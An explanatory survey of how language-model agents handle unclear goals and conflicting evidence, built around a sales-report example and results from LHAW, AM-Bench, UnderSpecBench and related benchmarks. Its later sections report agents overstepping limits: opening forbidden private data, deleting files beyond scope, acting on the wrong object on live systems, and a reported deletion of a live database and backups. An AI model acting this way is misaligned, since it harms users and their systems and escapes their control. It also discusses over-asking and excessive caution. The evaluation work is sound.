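# How reliably language-model agents handle unclear goals and conflicting evidence, and how to diagnose their failures by category

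## What counts as an unclear goal or conflicting evidence, and what should an agent do about it?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. By itself, the model only produces text. A tool is a program, such as a web search, file reader or email client, that the model invokes by writing a request in a set format. The program runs, its output is added to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next step, until it produces a final message. Some tool calls only fetch information. Others, such as sending an email or deleting a file, change things outside the conversation. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for extra care with these calls because their effects can be hard or impossible to reverse.

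The harness is the software around the model that assembles the text it sees, runs its tool calls and controls when it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. Testers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule for each. A run is one attempt at one task, and a trace is the full record of that run's messages, tool calls and tool results. Model output is partly random, so two runs of the same task can end differently, and testers usually do several. Computing resources can also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources, which is a reason to distrust small differences between two agents' scores.

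### Ambiguous, missing and conflicting information

Suppose a manager at a wholesaler writes to an agent: "Please do the third-quarter sales report from the spreadsheets in the shared folder and get it to the team." The folder holds two spreadsheets, one from the finance department that puts third-quarter sales at €412,000 and one from the sales department that puts them at €438,000. The manager wants a one-page table of revenue by region, based on finance's figures and sent to the four regional heads once the finance director has approved it, but hasn't written this down. Both spreadsheets must stay as they are.

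This request is underspecified, meaning that information the agent needs to do what the manager intends is missing or ambiguous. Missing information appears nowhere in the request, like the finance director's approval. Ambiguous information is present but has more than one reasonable reading, like "the team", which could mean the four regional heads or the whole sales department. Either problem can be hard to notice. An agent discovers that a file location is missing as soon as it tries to open the file, but nothing in the text shows that an approval rule is missing, and an ambiguous phrase can look clear to a reader who has thought of only one meaning.

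Conflicting evidence is a separate problem, in which two or more sources cannot all be right about the same thing at the same time. Even a flawless request from the manager might not fix it, because the agent could still find €412,000 in one file and €438,000 in the other.

It also matters what the information is for. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, sort it into the goal (the result the user wants), the context (the inputs, people and working details needed to produce it) and the constraints (permitted actions, approvals, things to preserve), and Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, use nearly the same scheme with inputs as a separate heading. Applied to the sales report, with a few extra documents in the folder, the combinations look like this:

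| | Goal | Context and inputs | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous** | "Sales report" could mean a table or a written commentary | "The spreadsheets" could mean both files or only the current one | "Get it to the team" may or may not permit a department-wide email |
| **Missing** | Nothing on whether to split sales by region or by product | Nothing on whether returned goods count | Nothing on the finance director's approval |
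| **Conflicting** | The meeting agenda lists a one-page table, the planning note a ten-page review | €412,000 in one file, €438,000 in the other | Two copies of the reporting policy name different approvers |

The headings describe the role of information, regardless of where it is stored. The manager's message doesn't include the approval rule, but a policy document in another folder might well include it.

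The rows overlap more than they appear to in the table. If finance counts invoices net of returns and the sales department counts orders, both totals are correct and don't conflict. The word "sales" was ambiguous, which nobody could have known before opening the files. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of ambiguity in ordinary search queries. For example, the first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so the question of when it came out has two answers. In many of their cases, the ambiguity appeared only after some research, so an agent that decides at the outset whether a request is clear is probably deciding too early.

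*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) avoids this problem by including only factual, unambiguous questions with a single answer. A question-answering system $\phi$ receives the question $q$ with one retrieved text $c_i$ at a time and returns an answer $a_i = \phi(q, c_i)$. The paper defines the evidence as conflicting exactly when some pair of answers differs, $a_i \neq a_j$. For the sales report, an agent would first specify the question ("third-quarter invoiced sales, net of returns") and then answer it from each spreadsheet separately. If the answers are still €412,000 and €438,000, the spreadsheets conflict. However, a system that misreads a column will produce a conflict that isn't there.

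A model can also draw on facts it retains from training. Surveys cited in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) therefore distinguish conflicts between a text and the model's memory, between texts, and within the memory itself. The two spreadsheets are a conflict between texts. If the model had also learned the wholesaler's published revenue in training, its memory would be a third source.

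Contradictory instructions are in one respect easier to handle than conflicting evidence, because they can be ranked by who gave them. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. So if the developer has ruled that no figures leave the company without approval and the manager, as the user, writes "send it today", the agent should follow the developer's rule. The ranking doesn't help with the €26,000 gap, because a figure isn't true just because the manager tells the agent to print it.

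### The responses open to an agent

Looking up the missing information is usually the least disruptive response, because it takes up only the agent's time. A notes tab in the sales department's spreadsheet may explain that its totals include returned goods, and the policy folder may name the approver. Searching fails when only the manager knows the answer, and an agent looking for context can open files it shouldn't.

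The agent has to ask about anything that only the manager knows. A clarification request is an explicit question to the user about information or permission the task needs, so an agent double-checking its own arithmetic doesn't count. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts someone, the work waits for the reply, and too many questions wear down the user's trust. Their ideal agent asks when the answer is valuable enough to outweigh these drawbacks. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions, partly out of concern that people who must confirm every small step get into the habit of confirming everything. If so, an agent that asks constantly ends up with less real oversight than one that seldom asks.

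An agent can keep working if it states its assumption, as in "I used finance's figures, net of returns; tell me if you wanted orders instead." OpenAI's document allows this and calls for a robust answer or a safe guess with the assumptions spelled out. If the agent doesn't state the assumption, the manager has no reason to check it. How far the agent should go on an assumption depends on what happens if it is wrong. A draft in a folder can be redone in a few minutes, but an email to forty people can't be unsent.

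The *Model Spec* gives two examples of a middle course between asking and assuming. When a user tells the model to book a business trip to London, it lists its assumptions in a single message (non-stop flights, a $4,000 limit, everything booked within 24 hours) and asks for one approval before it starts. In the other example, the user tells it to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead of deleting them, so that a wrong guess does no lasting damage.

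When evidence conflicts, the agent can also report the disagreement by giving both totals, saying where each comes from, and explaining which one the table uses and why. This works well when nobody can settle the conflict on the spot, and the manager would surely want to know that two departments' totals differ by €26,000. It works less well when one source is plainly worse. If the sales department's file were an abandoned draft from August, presenting the two totals side by side would make the draft seem more reliable than it is.

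Finally, the agent can stop. Stopping is most justified just before a step that cannot be undone, and OpenAI asks agents with unclear goals to minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could be expected to cause. But stopping can also be too cautious, and Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the character it wants for its Claude models, that the company considers the risks of excessive caution as real as the risks of harm.

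An agent can combine these responses. For the sales report, a sensible agent would read the notes tabs, build the table from finance's figures, state that choice and the €26,000 difference, and hold the email while it asks who "the team" is and whether anyone must approve the report first. This fits the general expectation in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that agents fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the world.

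### Completion, compliance and success

Scoring such behaviour takes at least two separate judgements. Completion is whether the agent produced the required result, and compliance is whether it kept to the task's rules. Success requires both. An agent that emails a correct table to the regional heads without the finance director's approval has completed the task but failed on compliance. If it builds the table and waits for an answer, it has complied but not yet completed the task. The grader should judge completion by the state of the world rather than the agent's closing message, because the agent may say it has saved the report when the folder is empty.

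Many benchmarks give only a single pass mark, which can blur the distinction. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Each agent has tools for accessing a database, a written company policy, and a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the customer and answers the agent's questions. A run passes if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contain the required facts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass and still break the policy, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. An agent can also fail despite serving the customer well. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 failed because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

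### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average over runs hides how the successes fall. Two measures bring this out. pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the share it solves in all k. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

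and the tester averages them over all tasks. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents whose average success is the same:

| Agent's record over three runs per task | Mean success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds once on every task | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Succeeds every time on a third of the tasks, never on the rest | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Which agent is better depends on the job. A manager who reads three drafts of the sales report and keeps the good one should prefer the agent with the higher pass@3. If the report goes out every week with nobody checking it, the manager should compare pass^3 instead, and the agent in the top row is unsuitable.

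Pass@k rewards guessing when requests are unclear. Suppose a request has two equally plausible readings, and an agent picks one at random and then does the work perfectly. It succeeds in half its runs. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (pass@3) is 87.5%, which looks like competence, but its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 12.5%.

A common shortcut estimates pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The shortcut works for a single task, or for tasks of equal difficulty, but goes badly wrong otherwise. In *τ-bench*, gpt-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks. Raising that to the eighth power gives 2%, but the measured pass^8 was about 25%. The agent evidently succeeded reliably on a sizeable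 group of tasks and erratically, rarely or never on others, which neither the 61% nor the 25% shows alone.

### Where the questions came from

Research on unclear questions began well before agents. In 2020, Min and colleagues found that over half of a sample of Google queries were ambiguous, and they asked systems to list every plausible answer, each with a reworded question, without asking the user anything. In the same year, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues announced the ClariQ challenge in *ConvAI3*, where systems had to score from 1 to 4 how much a request needed a clarifying question, and then choose one. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) combined the two approaches with 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with a clarifying question for the user. Research on conflicting evidence began with passages that contradicted what a model had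 memorised. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues altered a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and a model asked whom the country fought still answered Germany. Models gave the memorised answer in up to 20% or up to 75% of such cases, depending on the training data. Longpre and colleagues counted this as an error because they wanted systems to follow the text in front of them, but someone who wanted the truth about 1917 would count it as correct. According to Yao and colleagues, the first benchmarks for agents often put all the information into the opening instruction. Their *τ-bench* (2024) added a simulated customer from whom the agent had to draw out information, which was always available. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote the customer's instructions until they were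 certain that no ambiguity remained. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the successor, τ²-bench, let the simulated user call tools too and added 114 telecom tasks.

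## What fails when a goal, an input or a rule is left out?

Two benchmarks from 2026, LHAW and AM-Bench, put back the kind of ambiguity that Yao and colleagues had removed from *τ-bench*. Both start from well-specified tasks, remove or blur one kind of information at a time, and compare results across the versions, which are called matched variants. If an agent builds the sales report from the full request but fails once the spreadsheet's name is gone, the missing name is the likely cause. A failure on a different, vaguely worded task might just mean that the task was hard.

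### How LHAW makes a request incomplete

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, released LHAW in February 2026 with 285 incomplete requests. They adapted the requests from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use tools from many different services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real code. They kept only tasks that agents could do when given full information. On MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, each of three reference models had to solve the task in at least one of three runs. Agents rarely completed tasks in TheAgentCompany, so Pu and colleagues used a looser standard there and kept 13 tasks on which the models reached, on average, at least half of the grader's checkpoints (intermediate results that earn partial credit).

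A language model then reads each full request and marks the short pieces of information an agent depends on, such as a file name or a date range. It labels each piece as goal, constraint, input or context and gives it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses a wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value by itself. Together they give a priority for removal:

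$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A prescribed name for the output file scores 1, the maximum, because the task fails without it and nobody could guess it. The name of an input file scores 0.5 if the agent can find it by listing the folder. A universal default scores 0 no matter how much the task depends on it.

Next, the model rewrites the request to remove one or two of these pieces, by deleting them, making them vague or replacing them with a generic phrase. For example, one original request is to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code. Deleting the colour leaves only an instruction to change the header colour. Making it vague gives "a specific shade of blue", and the generic replacement is "an appropriate color". The released variants all use deletion.

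Finally, agents attempt each rewritten request several times, and Pu and colleagues sort the variants by what happened:

| Class | Result of the trial runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails, and the runs end in different states |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed and others don't |
| Benign | Every run succeeds despite the gap |
| New task | Every run fails in the same way, and a judge model finds that the agent did what the altered request said |

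Candidates are discarded if leaving out a detail turns the request into a new task. For example, if a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, an agent that returns all users has done nothing wrong. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.

Sorting variants by results is better than having someone judge their wording, since an obvious gap can turn out to be harmless. But Pu and colleagues expect the agent to ask a question only on outcome-critical variants. Their published code treats proceeding as the correct decision on a divergent variant, even though the agent failed it in at least one of three trial runs. That is a strange standard for a sales report that the agent produces once and nobody checks.

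### What the agents lost, and what they got back by asking

LHAW's main measure is pass@3, which is lenient towards guessing. Even so, the averages over all the models fell a long way:

| Benchmark | Full request | Information removed | Removed, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 47%. When it could question a simulated user who knew the original request, it reached 78%. Results on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret because several variants can come from one original task and the columns don't weight the tasks equally.

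The size of the fall also depends on the mix of variants, which Pu and colleagues chose. MCP-Atlas has 50 outcome-critical variants, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Without asking, Opus 4.5 solved 14%, 73% and 90% of these respectively, or 47% overall. With 20 outcome-critical variants and 50 benign ones, the same agent would have scored about 70%. So the 53-point fall isn't an estimate of how much incomplete requests lower success rates in ordinary work.

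On SWE-Bench Pro the selection matters even more. GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the others, which is the pattern to expect if its own failures had decided which ones were outcome-critical. Its score of 69% is therefore the share of variants in the other two classes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants without any help, so "critical" partly means "critical for a particular model". A model will also tend to do better on its next attempt at variants picked because it failed them three times, so some of the 22 points GPT-5.2 appeared to gain by asking may be due to chance. Most of them probably aren't, because GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, while Sonnet 4.5, which gained nothing, asked in 11%.

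The table gives results for each type of missing information, first when the agent could not ask questions and then when it could. The last column is for Sonnet 4.5 because Opus 4.5 has no result on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Missing | MCP-Atlas (Opus 4.5) | TheAgentCompany (Opus 4.5) | SWE-Bench Pro (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 42% → 73% | 29% → 41% | 64% → 71% |
| Constraint | 37% → 78% | 50% → 50% | 82% → 76% |
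| Input | 41% → 84% | 28% → 30% | 91% → 87% |
| Context | 92% → 92% | no variants | 92% → 92% |

No type of omission is consistently the most harmful. On MCP-Atlas, removing a goal, a constraint or an input hurt performance about equally. In code repair, a missing goal hurt most and a missing input hardly at all, perhaps because the agent can search the code for the file it needs. The evidence that missing context is harmless is limited. On MCP-Atlas, the percentages are consistent with a group of only twelve variants, and LHAW's context category covers only jargon, business rules and similar background.

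More elaborate prompting doesn't make up for a missing fact. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany with four prompting methods, including ones that made it plan first or assess its own work. When it had no user to ask, GPT-5.2 solved at most about 5% of the outcome-critical variants with any method.

### Vague wording and badly aimed questions

In a comparison of the three ways of rewriting requests from TheAgentCompany, replacing information with a vague phrase hurt performance more than deleting it. The agent, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a pass@3 of 29.6% when the information was deleted, 27.5% when a generic phrase replaced it and 19.2% when a vague one did. The number of benign variants fell from 15 with deletion to 5 with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas it may notice when information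 is missing. The scores fit that explanation, but it is a conjecture based on one model and 13 tasks.

Asking questions didn't restore the original scores, even though the simulated user had the missing facts. To find out why, Pu and colleagues had a judge model look for seven kinds of failure in the MCP-Atlas runs that contained questions. A run can have several kinds.

| Failure | What the agent does | Share of runs, lowest to highest model |
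|---|---|---|
| Question quality | Asks vaguely, bundles several questions together, or offers yes/no choices where it needs detail | 45–97% |
| Question targeting | Asks about the wrong thing and misses the critical gap | 35–47% |
| Information integration | Gets the right answer but ignores or misapplies it | 7–15% |
| Over-clarification | Repeats questions or asks about things already in the request | 8–38% |
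| Under-clarification | Asks too little for the amount of missing information | 21–31% |
| Timing and strategy | Asks too late or in an unhelpful order | 0–4% |
| Response misinterpretation | Misunderstands the user's answer | 8–30% |

Most of the first row consists of bundled questions, and it isn't obvious that bundling is a fault. The manager waiting for a sales report would probably rather get one message with three questions than three interruptions. Poor targeting is more worrying. Across the models, the judge found it in 41% of all runs with questions and in 58% of those that failed. Under-clarification was also more common in the failed runs, at 48% compared with 26% overall. Some of the other increases result from how the labels are defined. For example, the judge's instructions define one form of over-clarification partly by how little the questions improved performance, so a failed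 run is more likely to get that label.

### AM-Bench and its three signatures

AM-Bench, from October 2026, has a more regular design. Huang and colleagues took 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench and wrote seven versions of each. One version gives full information, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), three times per version. Each of the 20,160 runs had a five-minute limit.

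One task is to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. In the ambiguous-goal version, the request becomes "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." In the missing-goal version, the request names the file but leaves out what to produce. The agent also has tools that lead to irrelevant sources and tools that open private data it should not access. Graders check completion and compliance separately, always against the original, fully specified task.

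The table gives averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, each a word or smaller, and the number of tokens roughly tracks the cost of a run.

| Information | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
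| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended with neither the required result nor a broken rule, including all 60 runs of one task, setting up a mailing-list server. The token counts suggest that agents reacted in two ways. Many evidently gave up or stopped to ask early, since the median run used 58,400 tokens, compared with 74,300 for a fully specified run. Others kept working, and the tenth of runs that used the most tokens used at least 288,900 each, but more than four in five of those still didn't finish.

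Agents search more when context is ambiguous or missing, and these runs used on average 66,600 more tokens than fully specified ones. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness more closely and found that 75% of runs with ambiguous context consulted an irrelevant source, compared with about 1% of runs with full information. The extra searching mostly failed, and completion fell by 51 points, nearly as much as the 57 points for unclear goals. A tester could hardly tell the two problems apart from completion alone, but could do so from the token count.

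When constraints were unclear, agents completed tasks at a rate within five percentage points of the rate for fully specified tasks, but their compliance with the constraints fell to 46.6% and then 4.7%. Of the runs that completed their task, 77.5% violated a constraint, compared with 5.6% when the goal was unclear and 8.0% when the context was unclear.

These violations don't always show in the result. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a report from a website's access logs. When the constraints were ambiguous, it opened forbidden material in all three runs with Codex and in one of three with NanoBot. Yet all twelve of its reports, which covered both full information and ambiguous constraints in both harnesses, were byte-for-byte identical, so the violations were visible only in the log of tool calls.

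Each kind of gap lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. Excluding the runs that hit the time limit doesn't change the order of the conditions.

In all three AM-Bench domains, agents were less successful when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. This seems to contradict LHAW's finding about vague wording, but the two benchmarks make requests unclear in different ways. An ambiguous request in AM-Bench has several possible readings, including the intended one, and an agent may well do better with those than with none. LHAW's "specific shade of blue" leaves out the exact colour, just as deletion does, but sounds more like a complete instruction, so an agent may well do worse with it than with an obvious gap.

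### Rules that nobody told the agent

The 0.0% for missing constraints comes from grading agents against the original rules, even though their instructions no longer contain them. If the manager never mentions the finance director's approval and the agent emails the sales report, an AM-Bench grader would record a violation. This is a reasonable measure of what goes wrong for the user, but a poor measure of whether the agent behaved badly.

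Some of the requests do more than leave a rule out. One task is to find meeting times and draft an invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials. The missing-constraint version removes the warnings and adds this sentence to the request: "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that followed this sentence failed. Huang and colleagues explicitly allowed such sentences in their instructions to the model that drafted the variants, so the zero comes partly from requests that steer agents towards the forbidden material, not only from the missing rule.

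The ambiguous condition is better evidence because the agent has a written reason for caution. The request for meeting times still forbids clearly secret material, but the tools' descriptions present the protected items as part of the final submission. Across all tasks, more than half the runs in this condition still broke a rule.

Research on coding agents suggests what happens when a rule is removed and nothing replaces it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines overeager behaviour as out-of-scope action on a harmless request that the agent could have completed within its authority. In its example, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up a folder, and three destroyed an old configuration file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 500-scenario benchmark in which removing an explicit statement of the authorised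 scope raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. In AM-Bench, 95% of runs with constraints missing broke a rule. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but AM-Bench's invitation to open the forbidden files could explain a good part of the gap.

*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of harmless tasks across combinations of coding agents and models. Its scenarios had passed checks for how well they discriminate, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use.

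A fairer test leaves the rule out of the request but lets the agent discover it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), from the data company Labelbox, does this in 205 scenarios. For example, a user might say "Delete old documents to free up space" and expect the agent to spare active projects and files without backups. The agent can check for both before it deletes anything. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios, but the scenarios were selected to be hard. A model kept revising drafts until an agent failed them, and the final set includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. So leading models do miss discoverable requirements, but the 48.3% doesn't measure how often they would with a typical request.

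### Runs that stopped to ask

AM-Bench has no simulated user, so an agent that stops to ask for the missing goal gets no answer, and its run normally counts as incomplete. When the goal was missing, 12.5% of runs succeeded and 31.8% contained a question, so the unsuccessful runs include both agents that sensibly waited and agents that guessed wrong. Huang and colleagues examined runs of GLM-5.3 with Codex. In 112 of those with a missing goal, the agent stayed within the rules but didn't finish. It had asked for information in 55 of them and hadn't in the other 57.

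To estimate what an answer would have been worth, they replace the result of every run that contains a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. With $J$ for the observed success of a run (1 or 0), $C$ for whether it contains a question (1 or 0), and $F$ for the average success of the three fully specified runs, the estimate is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F.$$

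If an agent asks for clarification and fails, but succeeds in two of its three fully specified runs, the failed run counts as two-thirds of a success. On this basis, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% with missing goals and from 19.4% to 29.1% with missing context. It would reach only 3.2% with missing constraints, because agents asked in just 4.9% of those runs, probably because they had no reason to suspect a missing rule.

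These are optimistic estimates of what the questions could achieve. They assume that the user supplies everything missing, that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start, and that nothing it did before asking counts against it, even opening a forbidden file. LHAW measured the effect of asking with a simulated user, and Opus 4.5 regained 31 of the 53 points it had lost. But LHAW's agents were told that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it. Few managers would include such instructions in a request for a sales report. Neither benchmark shows how much asking would help in everyday use, which also depends on the value and timing of the questions.

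### The best agent changes with the request

Most published comparisons of agents use well-specified tasks, and AM-Bench suggests that such comparisons are poor predictors of which agent will handle a vague request well. The next table shows each model's success averaged over the four harnesses. The last three columns average the six incomplete conditions.

| Model | Success, full information | Success, incomplete | pass@3, incomplete | pass^3, incomplete |
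|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 21.0% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 32.4% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models narrowly lead when they have full information but come last when something is missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeds most often on incomplete requests, although GLM-5.3 is slightly more likely to succeed in all three runs. The ranking also depends on what is missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks last with full information but first when the goal is missing. However, 17.5% of its runs on incomplete requests timed out, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a longer time limit might well change its rank.

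The harness can matter as much as the model, and which harness handles unclear requests best depends on the model it runs. NanoBot has the lowest average success of the four harnesses on incomplete requests, yet GLM-5.3 in NanoBot has the highest success of all 20 combinations, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness reaches only 6.9%, although the two perform almost equally with full information (81.3% and 83.3%). Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raises DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 8.6 points and lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

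Small leads in average score are even less informative. Codex beats OpenClaw by 1.5 points on average, but it does better on only 24 of the 48 tasks and worse on 19. Someone choosing between the two for a particular job would learn more from trying both on that job a few times than from comparing their averages.

### Acting on the wrong thing

Deleting the wrong database may halt a company's operations, whereas reading the wrong spreadsheet only wastes some time. Requests to delete, restart or roll back things are routine in running software systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported case from 2026 in which an agent working on a company's test system deleted the company's live database and the backups.

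UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, contains 69 maintenance tasks based on documented incidents, security flaws or tool behaviour. Each task is worded in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 requests. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether the operation affects a contained development system or a shared live one. The system and the correct action stay the same. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent did the intended thing, touched the wrong object, or went further than the task required. Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of model and harness, with all requests for human approval switched off.

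The agent touched the wrong object or exceeded its scope in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the pairing. The paper's headline range is higher, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it covers only runs in which the agent acted. Safe success, meaning the agent took the right action and nothing more, ranged from 15.5% to 36.8% of all runs.

Leaving the object unclear did by far the most harm. When the request named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, and in 9.6% the agent acted on a wrong object. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" where several things were old, safe successes fell to 8.6% and actions on wrong objects rose to 75.1%. Unclear wording about the action reduced safe successes less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. This drop may overstate the effect of unclear wording, because the vaguer wordings also contain hints that the system is live.

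When several objects fit the description equally well, no agent can reliably pick the right one, so the 75.1% figure reflects a failure to stop rather than poor guessing. Some agents acted far more often than others. DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness acted in 83% of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in about half and usually asked a question when it stopped. DeepSeek V4 had the highest rate of safe success and also the highest rate of wrong objects, so ranking agents by safe success alone would put first the agent that most often chose the wrong object.

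The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared live ones, where a mistake could spread and nobody could undo it. They did not show the extra care that OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires before irreversible steps. UnderSpecBench tests risk more crudely than clarity, with two levels instead of four, but the effect of risk was close to zero for all five pairings.

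UnderSpecBench's results also qualify AM-Bench's findings on unclear context. AM-Bench classes an unidentified object as a context gap, and compliance stayed above 90% in such cases. The results differ largely because the agents were doing different things and the graders counted them differently. In AM-Bench, an agent that consults the wrong source usually uses extra tokens and leaves the task incomplete, but doesn't break an access rule. In UnderSpecBench, the agent changes the object it has picked, so the same kind of gap results in a deleted branch or a restarted service.

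How far a mistake spreads depends on what the agent is changing. For most kinds of task, such as closing a ticket or removing an old build, Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded their scope in 14% to 38% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. In these two categories, agents often have to use settings that many services share, so an agent can target the right service and still affect others. The agents worked in simulated systems with nobody to approve their commands, so these figures aren't forecasts of accident rates in companies that require approval. They do suggest that approval is most worth the interruption for tasks in these two categories.

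## Do agents ask the user when they should?

An agent in UnderSpecBench deleted the wrong branch, which one question to the user would have prevented. But an agent that asks about every file name saves the user no time. A short calculation shows which questions are worth asking.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, $L$ the loss if the guess is wrong, and $c$ the cost of asking, with $L$ and $c$ in the same unit, such as minutes of someone's time. An agent that acts on its guess loses nothing with probability $p$ and loses $L$ with probability $1 - p$, so its expected loss is $(1 - p) \times L$. An agent that asks pays $c$ for certain and then does the right thing. Asking is therefore better when

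$$(1 - p) \times L > c.$$

Suppose the agent preparing the sales report is 70% sure that "the team" means the four regional heads, and asking would take two minutes of the manager's time. If the agent is only saving a draft, a wrong recipient list would take three minutes to fix. The expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If it is about to send the email and a mistake would take an hour to correct, the expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so it should ask. At this level of confidence, asking saves time on average if a mistake would take more than about 6.7 minutes to fix.

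The agent has to estimate $p$ itself, and overconfidence makes it underestimate the expected loss from guessing. If it estimates a 98% chance of being right when its guesses are right only 70% of the time, it calculates an expected loss of 1.2 minutes from the hour-long error and sends the email.

The agent can also reduce the delay from asking and the harm from a wrong assumption. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that ask and wait from agents that ask while handing over a provisional version. The second approach spares the user the wait, though the agent may have to redo the work. The scheme also separates assumptions that the agent flags from those it presents as fact. Flagging an assumption lowers $L$, because the user can catch a mistake early.

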